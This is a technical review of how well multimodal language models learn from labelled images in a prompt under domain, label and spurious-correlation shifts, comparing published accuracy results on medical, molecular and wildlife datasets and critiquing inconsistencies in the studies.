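# Robustness of in-context learning in multimodal models under domain, label and spurious-correlation shifts

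## Learning from labelled images in a prompt, and three kinds of shift

In-context learning adapts a trained model to a task through labelled examples in its prompt, without changing the model's weights. Multimodal models, which are large language models that accept images as well as text and answer in text, can do image tasks this way. A user puts a few labelled images (the "examples") in the prompt, adds an unlabelled test image (the "query"), and asks for its label. A zero-shot prompt has instructions and a query but no examples.

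In-context learning matters most where retraining is impractical. Labels for specialised images are expensive, and few users have the computing resources to retrain a large model or access to the weights of a commercial one. These conditions also make it likely that the available examples differ from the images the user cares about. A hospital may have labelled scans only from another hospital, or a collection in which one disease is far more common than among its own patients. Such a difference between two datasets is called a distribution shift, and a method is robust to the extent that it remains accurate under one.

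### How a model processes the prompt

*In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?* (Rostami, 2026) describes the path from prompt to answer in four stages. A vision encoder, a neural network for images, turns each image into a list of feature vectors. A connector then maps those vectors into the space in which the language model represents words, turning each image into a series of "visual tokens" alongside the ordinary tokens (words or pieces of words). Some connectors are small networks that keep one token per feature vector, while others compress the features to a fixed number. The language model's layers then process the whole sequence. Their attention mechanism carries information from earlier positions to later ones, which is how the label of one image can affect the answer about another. A final step converts the last internal state into a probability for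 every possible next token.

With K examples, the prompt is the sequence

P_K = (x₁, v(y₁), x₂, v(y₂), …, x_K, v(y_K), x_q),

where each x is an image, y is its class, v(y) is the word that stands for the class, and x_q is the query. The predicted class is the one whose word has the highest probability as a continuation of P_K. Zero-shot is the case K = 0. The examples leave no trace in the weights, so the next prompt starts from the same model as before.

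Researchers who test commercial models usually score the written answer instead. In the template of Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Out-Of-Distribution Generalization of Multimodal Large Language Models*, every example repeats the question, the list of choices and a fixed answer format, and its label follows. A shorter prompt on the same pattern, for finding tumours in tissue, could run as follows:

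> [image of tissue patch 1] What does this patch show? Choices: normal, tumour. Answer: normal
>
> [image of tissue patch 2] What does this patch show? Choices: normal, tumour. Answer: tumour
>
> [image of tissue patch 3] What does this patch show? Choices: normal, tumour. Answer:

This prompt has two examples and one query, and the model's continuation after the last "Answer:" is its prediction.

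The model learned the meaning of label words such as "tumour" in training, so it may answer correctly without using the two examples. To separate the effect of the label words from that of the examples, Rostami replaces the natural names with invented words such as "blorp". Zero-shot accuracy is then at chance, so any accuracy above chance must come from the examples.

### From Frozen to commercial models

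The ability dates from 2021, when Tsimpoukelli, Menick and colleagues described a system called Frozen in *Multimodal Few-Shot Learning with Frozen Language Models*. They took a 7-billion-parameter language model trained only on text, kept its weights fixed, and trained a vision encoder on about three million captioned images. Frozen turned each image into two vectors and placed them among the word vectors. Although it was trained on single image–caption pairs, it accepted prompts with several images. On VQAv2, a benchmark of questions about pictures, its accuracy rose from 29.5% with no examples to 35.7% with one and 38.2% with four.

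Tsimpoukelli and colleagues also trained a control system on blacked-out images. Four examples raised its accuracy from 26.2% to 33.3%, a gain of 7.1 points, compared with 8.7 points for the system that could see the images. This suggests that much of the benefit came from the text of the examples, which shows the form of the task and the kind of answer expected.

In *Flamingo*, Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues (2022) scaled the idea up to 80 billion parameters and trained the model on about 43 million web pages in which text and images alternate. Flamingo compresses each image to 64 visual tokens and feeds them in through new layers placed between the language model's fixed layers. At any word, the new layers attend only to the image just before it, so information about earlier images has to pass through the language model's own attention. This arrangement let the model use 32 examples in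 a prompt, although its training sequences held at most five images. With those 32 examples, its accuracy on VQAv2 rose from 56.3% to 67.6%. The prompt for the lower figure contained two examples as text without their images, so that figure is not strictly zero-shot. The overview *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) treats Flamingo as representative of models that add learned visual adapters to a fixed language model.

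Studies of distribution shift then moved largely to commercial models. Zhou, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Adapting Large Multimodal Models to Distribution Shifts*, used Gemini, GPT-4V and Claude 3 Opus because they judged that the open models of the time mostly ignored the images and could not reliably choose from a list of answers. Zhang and colleagues restricted their in-context experiments to GPT-4V and Gemini for a similar reason. Much of the evidence therefore concerns a few closed systems that are now several generations old and whose training data outsiders cannot inspect. Rostami's experiments cover open models of 0.5 to 11 billion parameters as well as newer commercial ones.

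### Three kinds of shift

X is an image and Y is its label. The examples in the prompt come from a distribution P_ICL(X,Y), where ICL means in-context learning, and the queries come from P_test(X,Y). The examples are matched if the two distributions are equal and shifted otherwise. Zhang and colleagues study three kinds of shift, which can all be illustrated with one small case. A laboratory wants to sort patches of tissue into normal and tumour. It has slides from hospitals A and B, which stain them in visibly different colours, and the prompt has room for eight examples.

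In a domain shift, examples and queries come from different sources or styles. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of datasets for studying shifts, defines a domain d as a fixed distribution P_d over data that are alike in some way, such as slides from one hospital. Zhang and colleagues draw the examples from one predefined domain (P_ICL) and the queries from another (P_test). In the tumour case, the eight examples come from hospital A and the queries from hospital B, with both sets split evenly between the two classes. The colours differ between the hospitals' slides, but what counts as a tumour stays the same.

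A label shift changes only how common each label is. Formally, P_ICL(Y) ≠ P_test(Y), while P_ICL(X|Y) = P_test(X|Y), so the images within each class have the same distribution in the prompt examples and the test queries. All the slides now come from hospital A. Seven of the eight examples show tumours and one shows normal tissue, while the queries are still half tumour and half normal.

Bayes' rule shows why the mix can matter even though no image has changed:

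odds of tumour given the image = (frequency of such images among tumours ÷ frequency among normal patches) × (share of tumours ÷ share of normal patches).

An unclear patch might be of a kind that is half as common among tumours as among normal tissue. If tumour and normal patches are equally common, the odds that it is a tumour are 1 to 2, a probability of 33%, so "normal" is the better answer. If tumour patches outnumber normal ones seven to one, the odds rise to 3.5 to 1, a probability of 78%, and "tumour" is the better answer. A model that treats the mix in the prompt as the mix among the queries will get such patches wrong when the two mixes differ in this way. The mix makes little difference for unmistakable patches.

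The third kind, spurious correlation shift, concerns a feature that correlates with the label but does not determine it. Zhang and colleagues divide the image into invariant features Xv and spurious features Xs. The label depends only on the invariant features, Y = g(Xv, ε), where g is the same rule for examples and queries and ε is random noise. The shift occurs when P_ICL(Y|Xs) ≠ P_test(Y|Xs). In the tumour case, Xv is the shape and arrangement of the cells and Xs is the stain. The prompt now holds four tumour patches from hospital A and four normal patches from hospital B, and the queries reverse the pairing. A model that relied on the stain would get every query wrong, though it could get them all right by relying on the cells. Zhang and colleagues use this full reversal in their experiments, with two classes and two domains.

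| Kind of shift | The eight examples | The queries |
|---|---|---|
| None (matched) | Hospital B, 4 tumour and 4 normal | Hospital B, half tumour |
| Domain | Hospital A, 4 tumour and 4 normal | Hospital B, half tumour |
| Label | Hospital A, 7 tumour and 1 normal | Hospital A, half tumour |
| Spurious correlation | 4 tumour from A, 4 normal from B | Tumour from B, normal from A |

The notion of a spurious feature comes from work on training. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) built a standard demonstration in *Invariant Risk Minimization*. They gave handwritten digits from 0 to 4 one label and digits from 5 to 9 the other, then flipped a quarter of the labels at random, which caps the accuracy of any method based on shape at 75%. They coloured each digit red or green so that colour agreed with the label 80% or 90% of the time in the training data but only 10% in the test data. A network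 with ordinary training reached 87.4% on the training data and 17.1% on the test data, far below guessing, while a network given the same digits in grey scored 73.0% on the test data. Colour was the better predictor in the training data, so relying on it was a reasonable inference. Examples in a prompt can mislead a model in the same way, but a prompt holds only a handful of images, and the model also draws on what it learned before.

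### Real shifts mix the three

The formal definitions of label shift and spurious-correlation shift overlap. When seven of eight examples from hospital A show tumours, the share of tumours among patches with hospital A's stain is 7/8 in the prompt and 1/2 among the queries. That meets the formal condition for a spurious-correlation shift, although only the label mix has changed. The design of the experiment separates the two shifts. In the reversed pairing above, both labels and both hospitals are equally common in the prompt and among the queries, and only their combination changes.

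Data collected outside the laboratory are not balanced, so several shifts can occur together. Hospital B may stain differently, treat sicker patients and use another microscope. Koh and colleagues name patient population, staining and image acquisition as sources of variation between hospitals, and earlier research points to staining as the main one. The mixture is clearer in their wildlife data, where automatic cameras in different places differ in light, colour, angle, background and vegetation, and also in how often each species walks past. Moving to a new camera is therefore both a domain shift and a label shift. If one species appears mainly at one camera, the background there also becomes a spurious feature.

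Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the three shifts are "not orthogonal". They use only the domains that each dataset defines, but give conflicting accounts of what this achieves. In the 2024 version, they write that this restriction prevents them from isolating the effect of each factor. In the conference version, *On the Out-Of-Distribution Generalization of Large Multimodal Models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues present it as the way to isolate those effects. The earlier statement fits the design better, because two predefined domains can differ in any respect. Readers can therefore tell which domains a "domain shift" result involves, but not what differed between them.

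The rule that links image to label can also change. Arjovsky and colleagues argue that it tends to stay the same when people assign the label by looking at the image. It may vary when the label comes from elsewhere, as when an X-ray is labelled with a biopsy result. None of the three definitions covers a case where hospitals A and B disagree about what to call a tumour.

### Two gaps that are easy to confuse

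In this literature, "distribution shift" can mean either the gap between a model's training data and the queries, which can be called the pre-training gap, or the gap between the examples and the queries, which can be called the example gap. The three definitions above concern only the example gap.

The example gap and the pre-training gap vary independently. If the examples and queries are tissue patches from the same hospital, there is no example gap, but the pre-training gap may be wide because such patches are probably rare on the web. If the examples are sketches of dogs and horses and the queries are photographs of dogs and horses, the example gap is wide and the pre-training gap is narrow. The model might then do well without any examples, so good accuracy would be weak evidence that in-context learning is robust.

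Experimenters control the example gap, but the pre-training gap is hidden because companies seldom publish their training data. Zhou and colleagues estimate it by comparing zero-shot accuracy with random guessing, taking a small margin as a sign of a large gap. Among eleven public datasets, four medical ones stood out on this measure. The inference is loose, because accuracy near chance could also mean that the task is hard for any model, or that the model extracts useful features but fails to connect them with the class names. Zhang and colleagues favour the latter explanation. High accuracy is also ambiguous, since the test images may have been in the training data.

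### The comparisons a sound test needs

A test of robustness has to measure accuracy on the same queries under three conditions: zero-shot, with matched examples, and with shifted examples. Matched minus zero-shot accuracy is the gain from examples when there is no shift. Matched minus shifted accuracy is the accuracy lost to the shift. Shifted minus zero-shot accuracy shows whether imperfect examples are better than none. If the three accuracies were 50%, 70% and 65%, matched examples would add 20 points, the shift would remove 5 of them, and shifted examples would still be 15 points better than no examples.

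Leaving out any of the three can lead to a wrong conclusion. If accuracy is lower with shifted examples than with none, the shift may not be the cause, because matched examples can also lower accuracy. Rostami reports that Qwen2-VL-2B, a small open model, sorted photographs into four categories with 94% accuracy when given no examples and 38% when given 64 correctly labelled ones from the same distribution. A shift can also do a lot of harm even when accuracy rises from zero-shot to shifted examples, if matched examples would have raised it much more.

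Zhang and colleagues compare all three conditions only in their domain-shift experiment. For label shift, they compare each mix with a balanced prompt but give no zero-shot result. For spurious correlations, they give zero-shot accuracy but don't test matched examples, so a fall in accuracy could come from the misleading association or simply from having examples in the prompt.

Keeping the queries fixed reverses the usual practice for trained models, where the training data stay the same and the test data change. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) describes the usual practice in tumour detection, with training patches from three hospitals, one test set from the same slides and another from a fourth hospital. If the fourth hospital's slides are harder to read, part of the drop in accuracy comes from that difficulty. A prompt is easy to change, so an experimenter can keep one hospital's queries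 constant and swap the examples. Examples from the same hospital as the queries should then come from different slides, because neighbouring patches of one slide may be near-duplicates and would exaggerate the effect of the shift.

The number of examples, their order and the wording also need to be the same in the matched and shifted prompts, and the test needs to be repeated with different draws of examples. Zhou and colleagues paired 77 queries from one hospital with 50 different single examples from other hospitals and found that the answers varied widely with the example, so a single draw is a poor basis for judging the effect of a shift. They also report that a suitable example could have produced the right answer for 73 of the 77 queries, against a zero-shot accuracy of 54.55%. The 73 is an upper limit, because it assumes the best example for each query is chosen with hindsight. On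 a question with two possible answers, a model that guessed at random would also be right at least once in 50 attempts on nearly every query.

### Datasets that recur

Six datasets supply most of the experiments on these questions.

- Camelyon17 consists of lymph-node slides from breast cancer patients at five Dutch medical centres. The WILDS version has 455,954 patches of 96 × 96 pixels, and a patch counts as tumour if any pixel in its central 32 × 32 region does. Tumour and normal patches are equally common, which removes label shift between hospitals by construction.
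- HAM10000 has 10,015 close-up images of pigmented skin lesions in seven diagnostic classes, among them melanoma and ordinary moles.
- NIH-Chest has 112,120 frontal chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. Its labels cover fourteen diseases and come from automatic text mining, and one image can have several.
- iWildCam contains photographs from motion-triggered wildlife cameras. The WILDS version has 203,029 of them, from 323 cameras and with 182 species, and each camera is a domain.
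- DomainNet has 586,575 images of 345 kinds of everyday object in six styles: photographs, paintings, clip art, infographics, sketches and quick drawings.
- Coloured MNIST is the set of red and green digits by Arjovsky and colleagues. Later versions vary the colours and the task. Zhang and colleagues describe two classes but put chance at 10% in their zero-shot tests, which suggests that their models had to name the digit.

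## What examples add when they match the test data

Judging how much a shift hurts performance requires knowing how much matched examples help. Zhang and colleagues measured this before testing shifts. They tested 15 models zero-shot on 20 datasets to find where the models fail, looked for the cause, and then gave two of the models matched examples, mostly on tasks with poor zero-shot results.

### Zero-shot accuracy on everyday and specialised images

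Eleven of the 20 datasets contain everyday or synthetic images, such as photographs and sketches of common objects, pictures from wildlife cameras and handwritten digits. On these, Zhang and colleagues report average accuracies of 81.6% for Gemini 1.5, 70.9% for GPT-4 and 64.6% for Claude 3. Random guessing would average 11.5%. On DomainNet, which has 345 classes, Gemini reached 81.0%, compared with 65.5% for the best earlier method they list. They suspect that the models' training data included these kinds of image. Fmow, a dataset of satellite photographs, was an exception, with Gemini reaching 31.2% and Claude 3 doing no better than guessing.

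Of the other nine datasets, five are medical and four are molecular. The medical ones are Camelyon17, HAM10000, NIH-Chest, CT-XCOV (chest CT scans with and without COVID-19) and XCOVFour (chest X-rays showing COVID-19, bacterial pneumonia, viral pneumonia or healthy lungs). The molecular ones are versions of DrugOOD, where the task is to predict from a picture of a molecule whether it is active against a biological target. Across the nine, Gemini averaged 45.6% and GPT-4 42.6%, compared with 38.3% for guessing and 79.9% for methods trained for each task.

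Zhang and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that all the models were close to random on all nine datasets. On HAM10000, where guessing among the seven classes would give 14.3%, Gemini scored 57.1% and GPT-4 48.7%. Jiang, Irvin and colleagues (2024), in *Many-Shot In-Context Learning in Multimodal Foundation Models*, used a sample of HAM10000 with equal numbers from each class and still measured 33% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 35% for GPT-4o. On Camelyon17, Gemini 1.5 scored 48.5% in one study and 71.0% in the other. The prompts and test samples differed, and Jiang and colleagues put several queries in each prompt, which by itself raised zero-shot accuracy on some datasets. A score near chance can therefore reflect the set-up as well as the model.

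Some scores are too low for poor vision to explain. Kosmos-2, a small open model, scored zero on seven of the nine datasets, much worse than picking at random from the list of possible answers. It presumably failed to give an answer from the list.

### Looking for the cause

Zhang and colleagues considered three explanations for the poor results. A model may misinterpret the specialist terms in the prompt, or its vision encoder may miss the relevant features. The third possibility, which they call a "mapping deficiency", is that the model captures both the terms and the features but cannot link them because its training data included too few specialised images.

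To test whether the models' errors came from misunderstanding the vocabulary, the researchers wrote longer prompts that introduced the field and described what each class looks like. The HAM10000 prompt, for example, described melanomas as asymmetrical moles with irregular borders and several colours. Gemini's average rose by only 1.4 points, and GPT-4's fell by 22.8 points to 19.8%.

GPT-4's fall is hard to interpret. On three of the DrugOOD sets, it answered only 2% to 6% of the queries correctly, although each had two possible answers. A model that misread the terms would still score about 50%, so most of the replies were probably refusals or answers in the wrong form. The 22.8-point fall also seems to combine scores from two versions of GPT-4. The conference paper repeats the exact long-prompt scores from the 2024 version of the paper but compares them with new zero-shot scores. In the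 2024 version, Zhang and colleagues took both sets of scores from GPT-4V, and the fall was 18.5 points.

They also gave the models a comprehension test. GPT-4o wrote questions about the prompts, other models answered them, and GPT-4o graded the answers from 0 to 10. Gemini 1.5 and Qwen2-VL averaged at least 9 on every prompt, while randomly shuffled answers averaged 3 or less. GPT-2, a text-only model from 2019, received up to 6.7, so the grading was fairly generous. The results make it unlikely that the models failed to read the prompts. A bigger limitation than the grading is that the test can't show whether the models connected the words with anything visible, because a model can answer questions about a description of melanoma without being able to recognise an irregular border in a picture.

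For the vision encoder, Zhang and colleagues used a linear probe. The encoder stays fixed and turns each image into a list of features z. A simple classifier then computes a score for every class,

scores = Wz + b,

and only W and b are fitted to labelled images. If the highest score picks the right class on unseen images, the features must already separate the classes. The encoder was CLIP, which learned to match images with captions and which many open multimodal models use as a component. On HAM10000 the probe reached 84.0%, against 21.9% for CLIP when it matched the images directly to the class names. On the COVID-19 CT scans the figures were 83.0% and 50.0%, and on the assay version of DrugOOD 76.0% and 29.2%.

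Two of the probe's results look suspiciously high. It scored 100% on Fmow and 74.0% on NIH-Chest, while the best published methods in the same paper reached 38.0% and 29.4%. The probe's test samples were probably easier or had fewer classes. The comparison also omits Camelyon17, and the probe can't be applied to GPT-4 or Gemini because their encoders are not public. The conclusion about those two models therefore assumes that their features are at least as good as CLIP's.

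After ruling out vocabulary and features, Zhang and colleagues are left with the missing link as the explanation, but they do not consider the form in which the image reaches the model. This can have a large effect. In *How Seemingly Inconsequential Design Choices Dictate Performance of LLMs in Pathology* (2026), changes to the visual input alone raised GPT-5's accuracy from 15.1% to 43.9% on one set of tissue slides (TCGA) and from 38.1% to 71.6% on another (GTEx). Zhang and colleagues would not have been able to distinguish such an effect from missing knowledge.

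*Why are Visually-Grounded Language Models Bad at Image Classification?* (2024), which deals mainly with ordinary image benchmarks, supports their explanation more directly. The models contained the information needed to classify an image, but they could use it only for classes that had occurred often enough in training. With enough training data, they matched the best dedicated classifiers. So more training can teach models to use this information, but that doesn't show whether a few images in a prompt can do the same.

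### Two to eight matched examples

Zhang and colleagues put this question to GPT-4 and Gemini. They divided the domains and categories of each dataset into two balanced groups, took equal numbers of queries per category, and drew 2, 4 or 8 examples from the same distribution. The conference version gives these accuracies, in per cent:

| Dataset | GPT-4, 0 examples | 2 | 4 | 8 | Gemini, 0 examples | 2 | 4 | 8 |
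|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCOVFour | 45.3 | 68.8 | 83.1 | 84.3 | 74.2 | 87.0 | 84.2 | 79.8 |
| iWildCam | 64.2 | 72.8 | 89.0 | 92.7 | 97.5 | 96.7 | 97.8 | 97.8 |
| NIH-Chest | 63.4 | 63.4 | 72.0 | 73.6 | 58.5 | 62.6 | 66.3 | 69.3 |
| HAM10000 | 54.4 | 64.5 | 66.7 | 64.0 | 53.3 | 70.8 | 65.6 | 75.6 |
| CT-XCOV | 50.0 | 47.1 | 65.8 | 59.1 | 54.3 | 57.1 | 61.5 | 81.3 |
| Camelyon17 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 56.8 | 45.2 | 53.2 | 50.5 | 58.5 | 50.4 |
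| DrugOOD, protein | 46.3 | 44.9 | 47.5 | 47.5 | 48.0 | 53.2 | 56.3 | 54.6 |
| DrugOOD, size | 30.3 | 32.5 | 29.2 | 35.5 | 45.2 | 40.8 | 45.5 | 50.1 |
| DrugOOD, assay | 44.7 | 45.4 | 50.0 | 39.5 | 48.8 | 46.5 | 43.8 | 46.5 |

The largest gains were on XCOVFour, where eight examples nearly doubled GPT-4's accuracy, and on CT-XCOV, where they raised Gemini's by 27 points. On Camelyon17, both models improved slightly with four examples but fell below their zero-shot accuracy with eight. On the molecular datasets, most scores stayed at or below 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing.

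Zhang and colleagues write that accuracy rose consistently with the number of examples on XCOVFour, iWildCam, NIH-Chest and HAM10000. In their table, this holds for only four of the eight combinations of model and dataset. Gemini's accuracy on XCOVFour peaked with two examples and was seven points lower with eight. The older Gemini in the 2024 version also peaked at two. The size of the gains also varied between versions. Eight examples improved GPT-4V's accuracy on HAM10000 by 20.3 points in the 2024 version, but improved the newer GPT-4's by only 9.6.

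The zero-example columns are not comparable with the zero-shot results above. GPT-4 scored 9.8% on NIH-Chest in the first round of tests but 63.4% here with no examples, because the samples differ and the regrouped task is evidently much easier. Eight examples raised the score to 73.6%, a gain of 10 points. Measuring from the earlier 9.8% would wrongly give a gain of 64. The study also diagnosed the missing link on one version of the task and tested the remedy on another.

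### Whether the examples supply a missing link

Zhang and colleagues take the gains as further evidence for a mapping deficiency, reasoning that examples raise accuracy by providing missing links between features and labels. But examples also show what kind of answer is expected, which seemed to explain much of their benefit in the Frozen experiments. The matched-example experiment has no control with blacked-out images, so it can't separate the two effects.

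On DrugOOD, a linear probe on CLIP features reached 76.0% on the assay version and 77.1% on the size version, so the features were good enough. If the models lacked only the link between features and labels, matched examples should have helped, yet neither model got past about 50%. Eight examples may be too few. The features have hundreds of dimensions, so a flat boundary can divide eight typical points into two classes in every possible way. The examples therefore rule out very little, and the model must already have learned which differences are likely to matter. On this view, examples help a model choose among links it has partly learned, which would explain why they work for chest X-rays but not for molecules. Zhang and colleagues give a similar explanation, that predicting molecular activity takes extensive knowledge and training data.

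To test whether far more examples would help, Jiang and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o up to almost 2,000 examples on 14 datasets, with classes balanced in the classification tasks. On the assay version of DrugOOD, the best results were 55.5% for Gemini and 55.0% for GPT-4o. There may have been no gain at all, because sampling error alone is about 3.5 points with 200 test molecules, and these are the best results from several set sizes. A shortage of examples therefore does not fully explain the weak results. However, DrugOOD's official split puts different laboratory assays in the training and test data, so if Jiang and colleagues kept that split, their examples did not strictly match the test data.

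On other specialised images large prompts did help. Gemini's accuracy rose from 33.3% to 56.5% on HAM10000, from 25.8% to 55.0% on photographs of the retina, and from 36.2% to 74.2% on satellite images of land use (EuroSAT). Most of this came after the first few examples: seven examples added about 7 points on HAM10000, and the rest of the set another 16. To summarise the trend, Jiang and colleagues fitted the line

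accuracy with N examples ≈ zero-shot accuracy + b · log₁₀(N + 1),

where b is roughly the gain from ten times as many examples. For Gemini, b was 20.6 points on EuroSAT and 6.9 on HAM10000.

GPT-4o's accuracy on Camelyon17 rose from 77% to a best of 90%, but the slope of its fitted line (b) was 1.0, which amounts to a gain of 3 points for 1,000 examples. The 90% was the peak of an uneven curve measured on 100 test images. GPT-4o's accuracy often dropped at first and recovered only with many more examples. Two open models, Llama 3.2-Vision and InternLM-XComposer2.5, did not benefit from examples.

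### Choosing similar examples

Matched examples can also help more when they are selected for each query. Ferber, Wölflein and colleagues (2024), in *In-context learning enables multimodal large language models to classify cancer pathology images*, first had GPT-4V classify randomly chosen patches of bowel tissue as tumour or normal. Its accuracy was 61.7% without examples, 78.3% with five per class and 90.0% with ten. They then tried retrieval, which means picking the labelled images most similar to the query. On lymph-node patches from the PatchCamelyon dataset, ten random examples per class raised accuracy from 60.0% to 75.0%, and ten retrieved ones raised it to 88.3%.

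Ferber and colleagues conclude that GPT-4V can match or outperform specialised networks. It beat small networks trained on the same few images by 3.3 percentage points on colon polyps and 6.6 on lymph nodes, a difference of two and four images out of the 60 tested per task. The retrieval step also drew on specialised training, because it measured similarity with Phikon, an encoder trained on pathology images. On the polyps, a simple vote among the most similar images by Phikon's measure was 10 points more accurate than GPT-4V with ten examples per class.

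Their breakdown by class shows that, without examples, GPT-4V recognised every tumour patch in PatchCamelyon but also called 80% of the normal patches tumours, which left its overall score near chance. With ten retrieved examples per class, it got 80% of the normal patches right and still found nearly all the tumours. The examples may have taught it what normal tissue looks like, or they may have corrected a bias towards answering "tumour" in a model that could already tell the two apart to some degree. Overall accuracy can't distinguish these explanations, and only the first fits the idea of a missing link.

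### Results from 2025 and 2026

Newer commercial models score somewhat higher on tissue images before they are given any examples. *Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Research*, a 2026 study of six models including Claude Opus 4.6, ChatGPT 5.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, found an average accuracy of 69.4% on 58 images of breast tissue without examples. Always giving the more common answer would have scored 55.2%. But progress between generations has been uneven. In *Evaluating GPT-5 as a Multimodal Clinical Reasoner* (2026), GPT-5 and GPT-4o scored almost the same on breast tissue (71.7% and 71.5%) and were only about two points apart on brain tumour scans (43.7% and 41.5%).

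Even carefully chosen examples do not help every model. For *SMMILE*, a benchmark by Rieff, Varma and colleagues (2025), eleven medical experts wrote 111 problems and picked the examples for each by hand. When another language model graded the answers, the examples raised scores by an average of 8 points across 15 models. GPT-4o rose from 32.6% to 49.9%, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 37.2% to 36.2%. Seven models did worse with examples than a baseline that copied the answer from a random example. Human graders found gains of 10 points for GPT-4o and 5 for Claude. Rieff and colleagues suspect that the automatic grader was too lenient with answers that imitated the wording of the examples.

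The effect of adding examples seems to depend heavily on how familiar the images are. In *Decompose, Compare, and Decide*, Wang, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) tested three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with five classes at a time and one example of each. On six standard datasets, adding the examples lowered the accuracy of all three models, for example from 95.1% to 84.9% for Qwen3-VL. On six unusual datasets, including Lego bricks, hieroglyphs and yoga poses, accuracy rose from 57.0% to 76.9% for Qwen3-VL and from 47.9% to 64.5% for Qwen2.5-VL, but fell from 50.8% to 49.5% for InternVL3. This contrast partly follows from how the paper defines an unusual dataset, which is one with low zero-shot accuracy and a clear gain from a single example per class.

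Wang and colleagues next replaced the class names with "Class 1" to "Class 5", so that only the examples connected images with labels. On the unusual datasets, Qwen3-VL fell to 26.6% and InternVL3 to 23.4%, close to the 20% expected from guessing, though Qwen2.5-VL kept 60.4%. They then showed the query beside one example at a time, asked the model whether the two belonged to the same class, and chose the class with the strongest "Yes". This brought Qwen3-VL to 68.9% and InternVL3 to 73.8% without any class names. Both models could compare the images well enough, but they could not use several labelled examples in one prompt to attach a new label to what they saw.

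Retrieved examples worked better than random ones or none for classifying wound photographs. In *In-Context Learning for Wound Classification with Small Multimodal Language Models*, Martvel, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) ran eleven models on a laptop. As a control, they used a similarity-weighted vote among the retrieved images, without a language model. The larger models beat the vote, so they did more than copy the labels of similar images. The best, Qwen 3.5 with 27 billion parameters, reached 87.2% on a ten-class dataset and 67.8% on a nine-class one. Adding more than 8 to 10 examples helped little.

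Accuracy levelled off similarly in an astronomy task where Gemini had to separate real events in the sky from image faults. In *Textual interpretation of transient image classifications from large language models*, Stoppa, Bulmus and colleagues (2025) gave it 15 examples per telescope, each with an astronomer's explanation, and measured an average accuracy of 93%. For one telescope they also tried smaller sets. Compared with 15 examples, accuracy was half a point lower with 12, 1.4 points lower with six and 6.9 points lower with three. They report no zero-shot result, so it is unknown how much the first three examples contributed.

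Errors on rare cases seem harder to fix with examples. In *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (2025), GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick answered questions about medical images less accurately when the anatomy was unusual than when it was typical. Adding two examples of the same type of question to the prompt, one showing typical anatomy and one showing unusual anatomy, did not close the gap.

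## Domain shift between the examples and the test images

When matched examples are unavailable, a user can use labelled images from another source instead. Three groups have tested this, and their results seem to conflict. Zhang and colleagues found that examples from another domain helped GPT-4 and Gemini almost as much as matched ones. Zhou and colleagues found that a single random example from another domain lowered Gemini's average accuracy on all four medical datasets they tested. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Mimicking or Reasoning*, found that examples from another dataset often added little or nothing when open models answered questions about pictures.

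### Three experiments

In their domain-shift experiment, Zhang and colleagues took the examples from one domain of each dataset and the queries from another. The 2024 version of their paper gives numbers for some of the gains. The table compares these with the gains from matched examples in the same version, in percentage points above zero-shot accuracy.

| Dataset and model | Examples | Gain, matched | Gain, shifted |
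|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam, GPT-4V | 2 | 14.6 | 16.2 |
| iWildCam, GPT-4V | 8 | 36.6 | 28.8 |
| HAM10000, GPT-4V | 8 | 20.3 | 13.9 |
| HAM10000, Gemini | 8 | 18.2 | 18.2 |
| CT-XCOV, Gemini | 2 | −1.0 | 24.5 |
| CT-XCOV, Gemini | 4 | 29.2 | 27.5 |

With eight examples, GPT-4V scored 7.8 points lower on wildlife photographs and 6.4 points lower on skin lesions when the examples were shifted rather than matched. These losses were about a fifth and a third, respectively, of the gains from matched examples. Gemini's score on skin lesions did not drop. On the chest CT scans, two shifted examples apparently gave a score 25 points higher than two matched ones. There is no obvious reason why scans from the wrong source should help that much more, so the gap probably depends on which scans the researchers happened to draw. If chance can produce a gap of that size, the experiment is too imprecise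 to establish or rule out a loss of 6 to 8 points.

Zhang and colleagues summarise the result in conflicting ways. The abstract of the conference version lists domain shifts among the weaknesses of in-context learning, alongside label shifts and spurious correlation shifts. In the list of contributions, they write that the other two significantly hinder generalisation "while domain shifts do not", and the conclusion leaves domain shifts out. The numbers fit the list of contributions better than the abstract. However, they come from one pair of domains per dataset, and the description of CT-XCOV gives the number of scans with and without COVID-19 but does not name the domains. Readers therefore can't tell what kind of shift Gemini was robust to on that dataset.

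Zhou and colleagues used samples of 450 images from Camelyon17, HAM10000, NIH-Chest and a set of COVID-19 and pneumonia images. Each domain in turn supplied the queries while the others supplied the examples. One randomly chosen example lowered Gemini's accuracy by 0.3 points on Camelyon17 and 8.2 on the COVID set. The losses on HAM10000 and NIH-Chest were 4.2 and 3.7 points according to the paper's text, but 6.9 and 4.3 when calculated from its tables.

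The averages also hide opposite effects. The COVID images fall into two domains, and random examples cut Gemini's accuracy from 62.2% to 38.7% on one and raised it from 44.2% to 49.9% on the other. A general tendency for examples from another domain to confuse the model would not explain both changes.

Huang and colleagues used two datasets of questions about images. OK-VQA questions require outside knowledge, such as what a rack on a bus is for, while TextVQA questions are about words visible in the image. They took the queries from one dataset and the examples from either the same dataset or the other one, and counted an answer as correct only if it exactly matched an accepted answer. The accuracy of OpenFlamingo, an open model built on Flamingo's design, rose steadily with the number of examples from the same dataset. With examples from the other dataset, it hardly rose and sometimes fell.

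### What could reconcile them

Differences between models can't be the whole explanation, because Zhang et al. and Zhou et al. report opposite results for what appears to be the same model on the same dataset. In one study, Gemini Pro gained 18.2 points on HAM10000 from eight shifted examples. In the other, its accuracy fell with one random example and fell further as the number rose to seven.

The tasks and prompts differed in ways that could matter. A single example shows only one class, which in a seven-class task is usually the wrong answer for the query, so a model that favours labels it has just seen will make more errors. Zhang and colleagues used at least two examples and balanced the classes when they drew matched examples. Their regrouped task was also easier. Gemini's zero-shot accuracy on it was 54%, compared with 33% in the other study.

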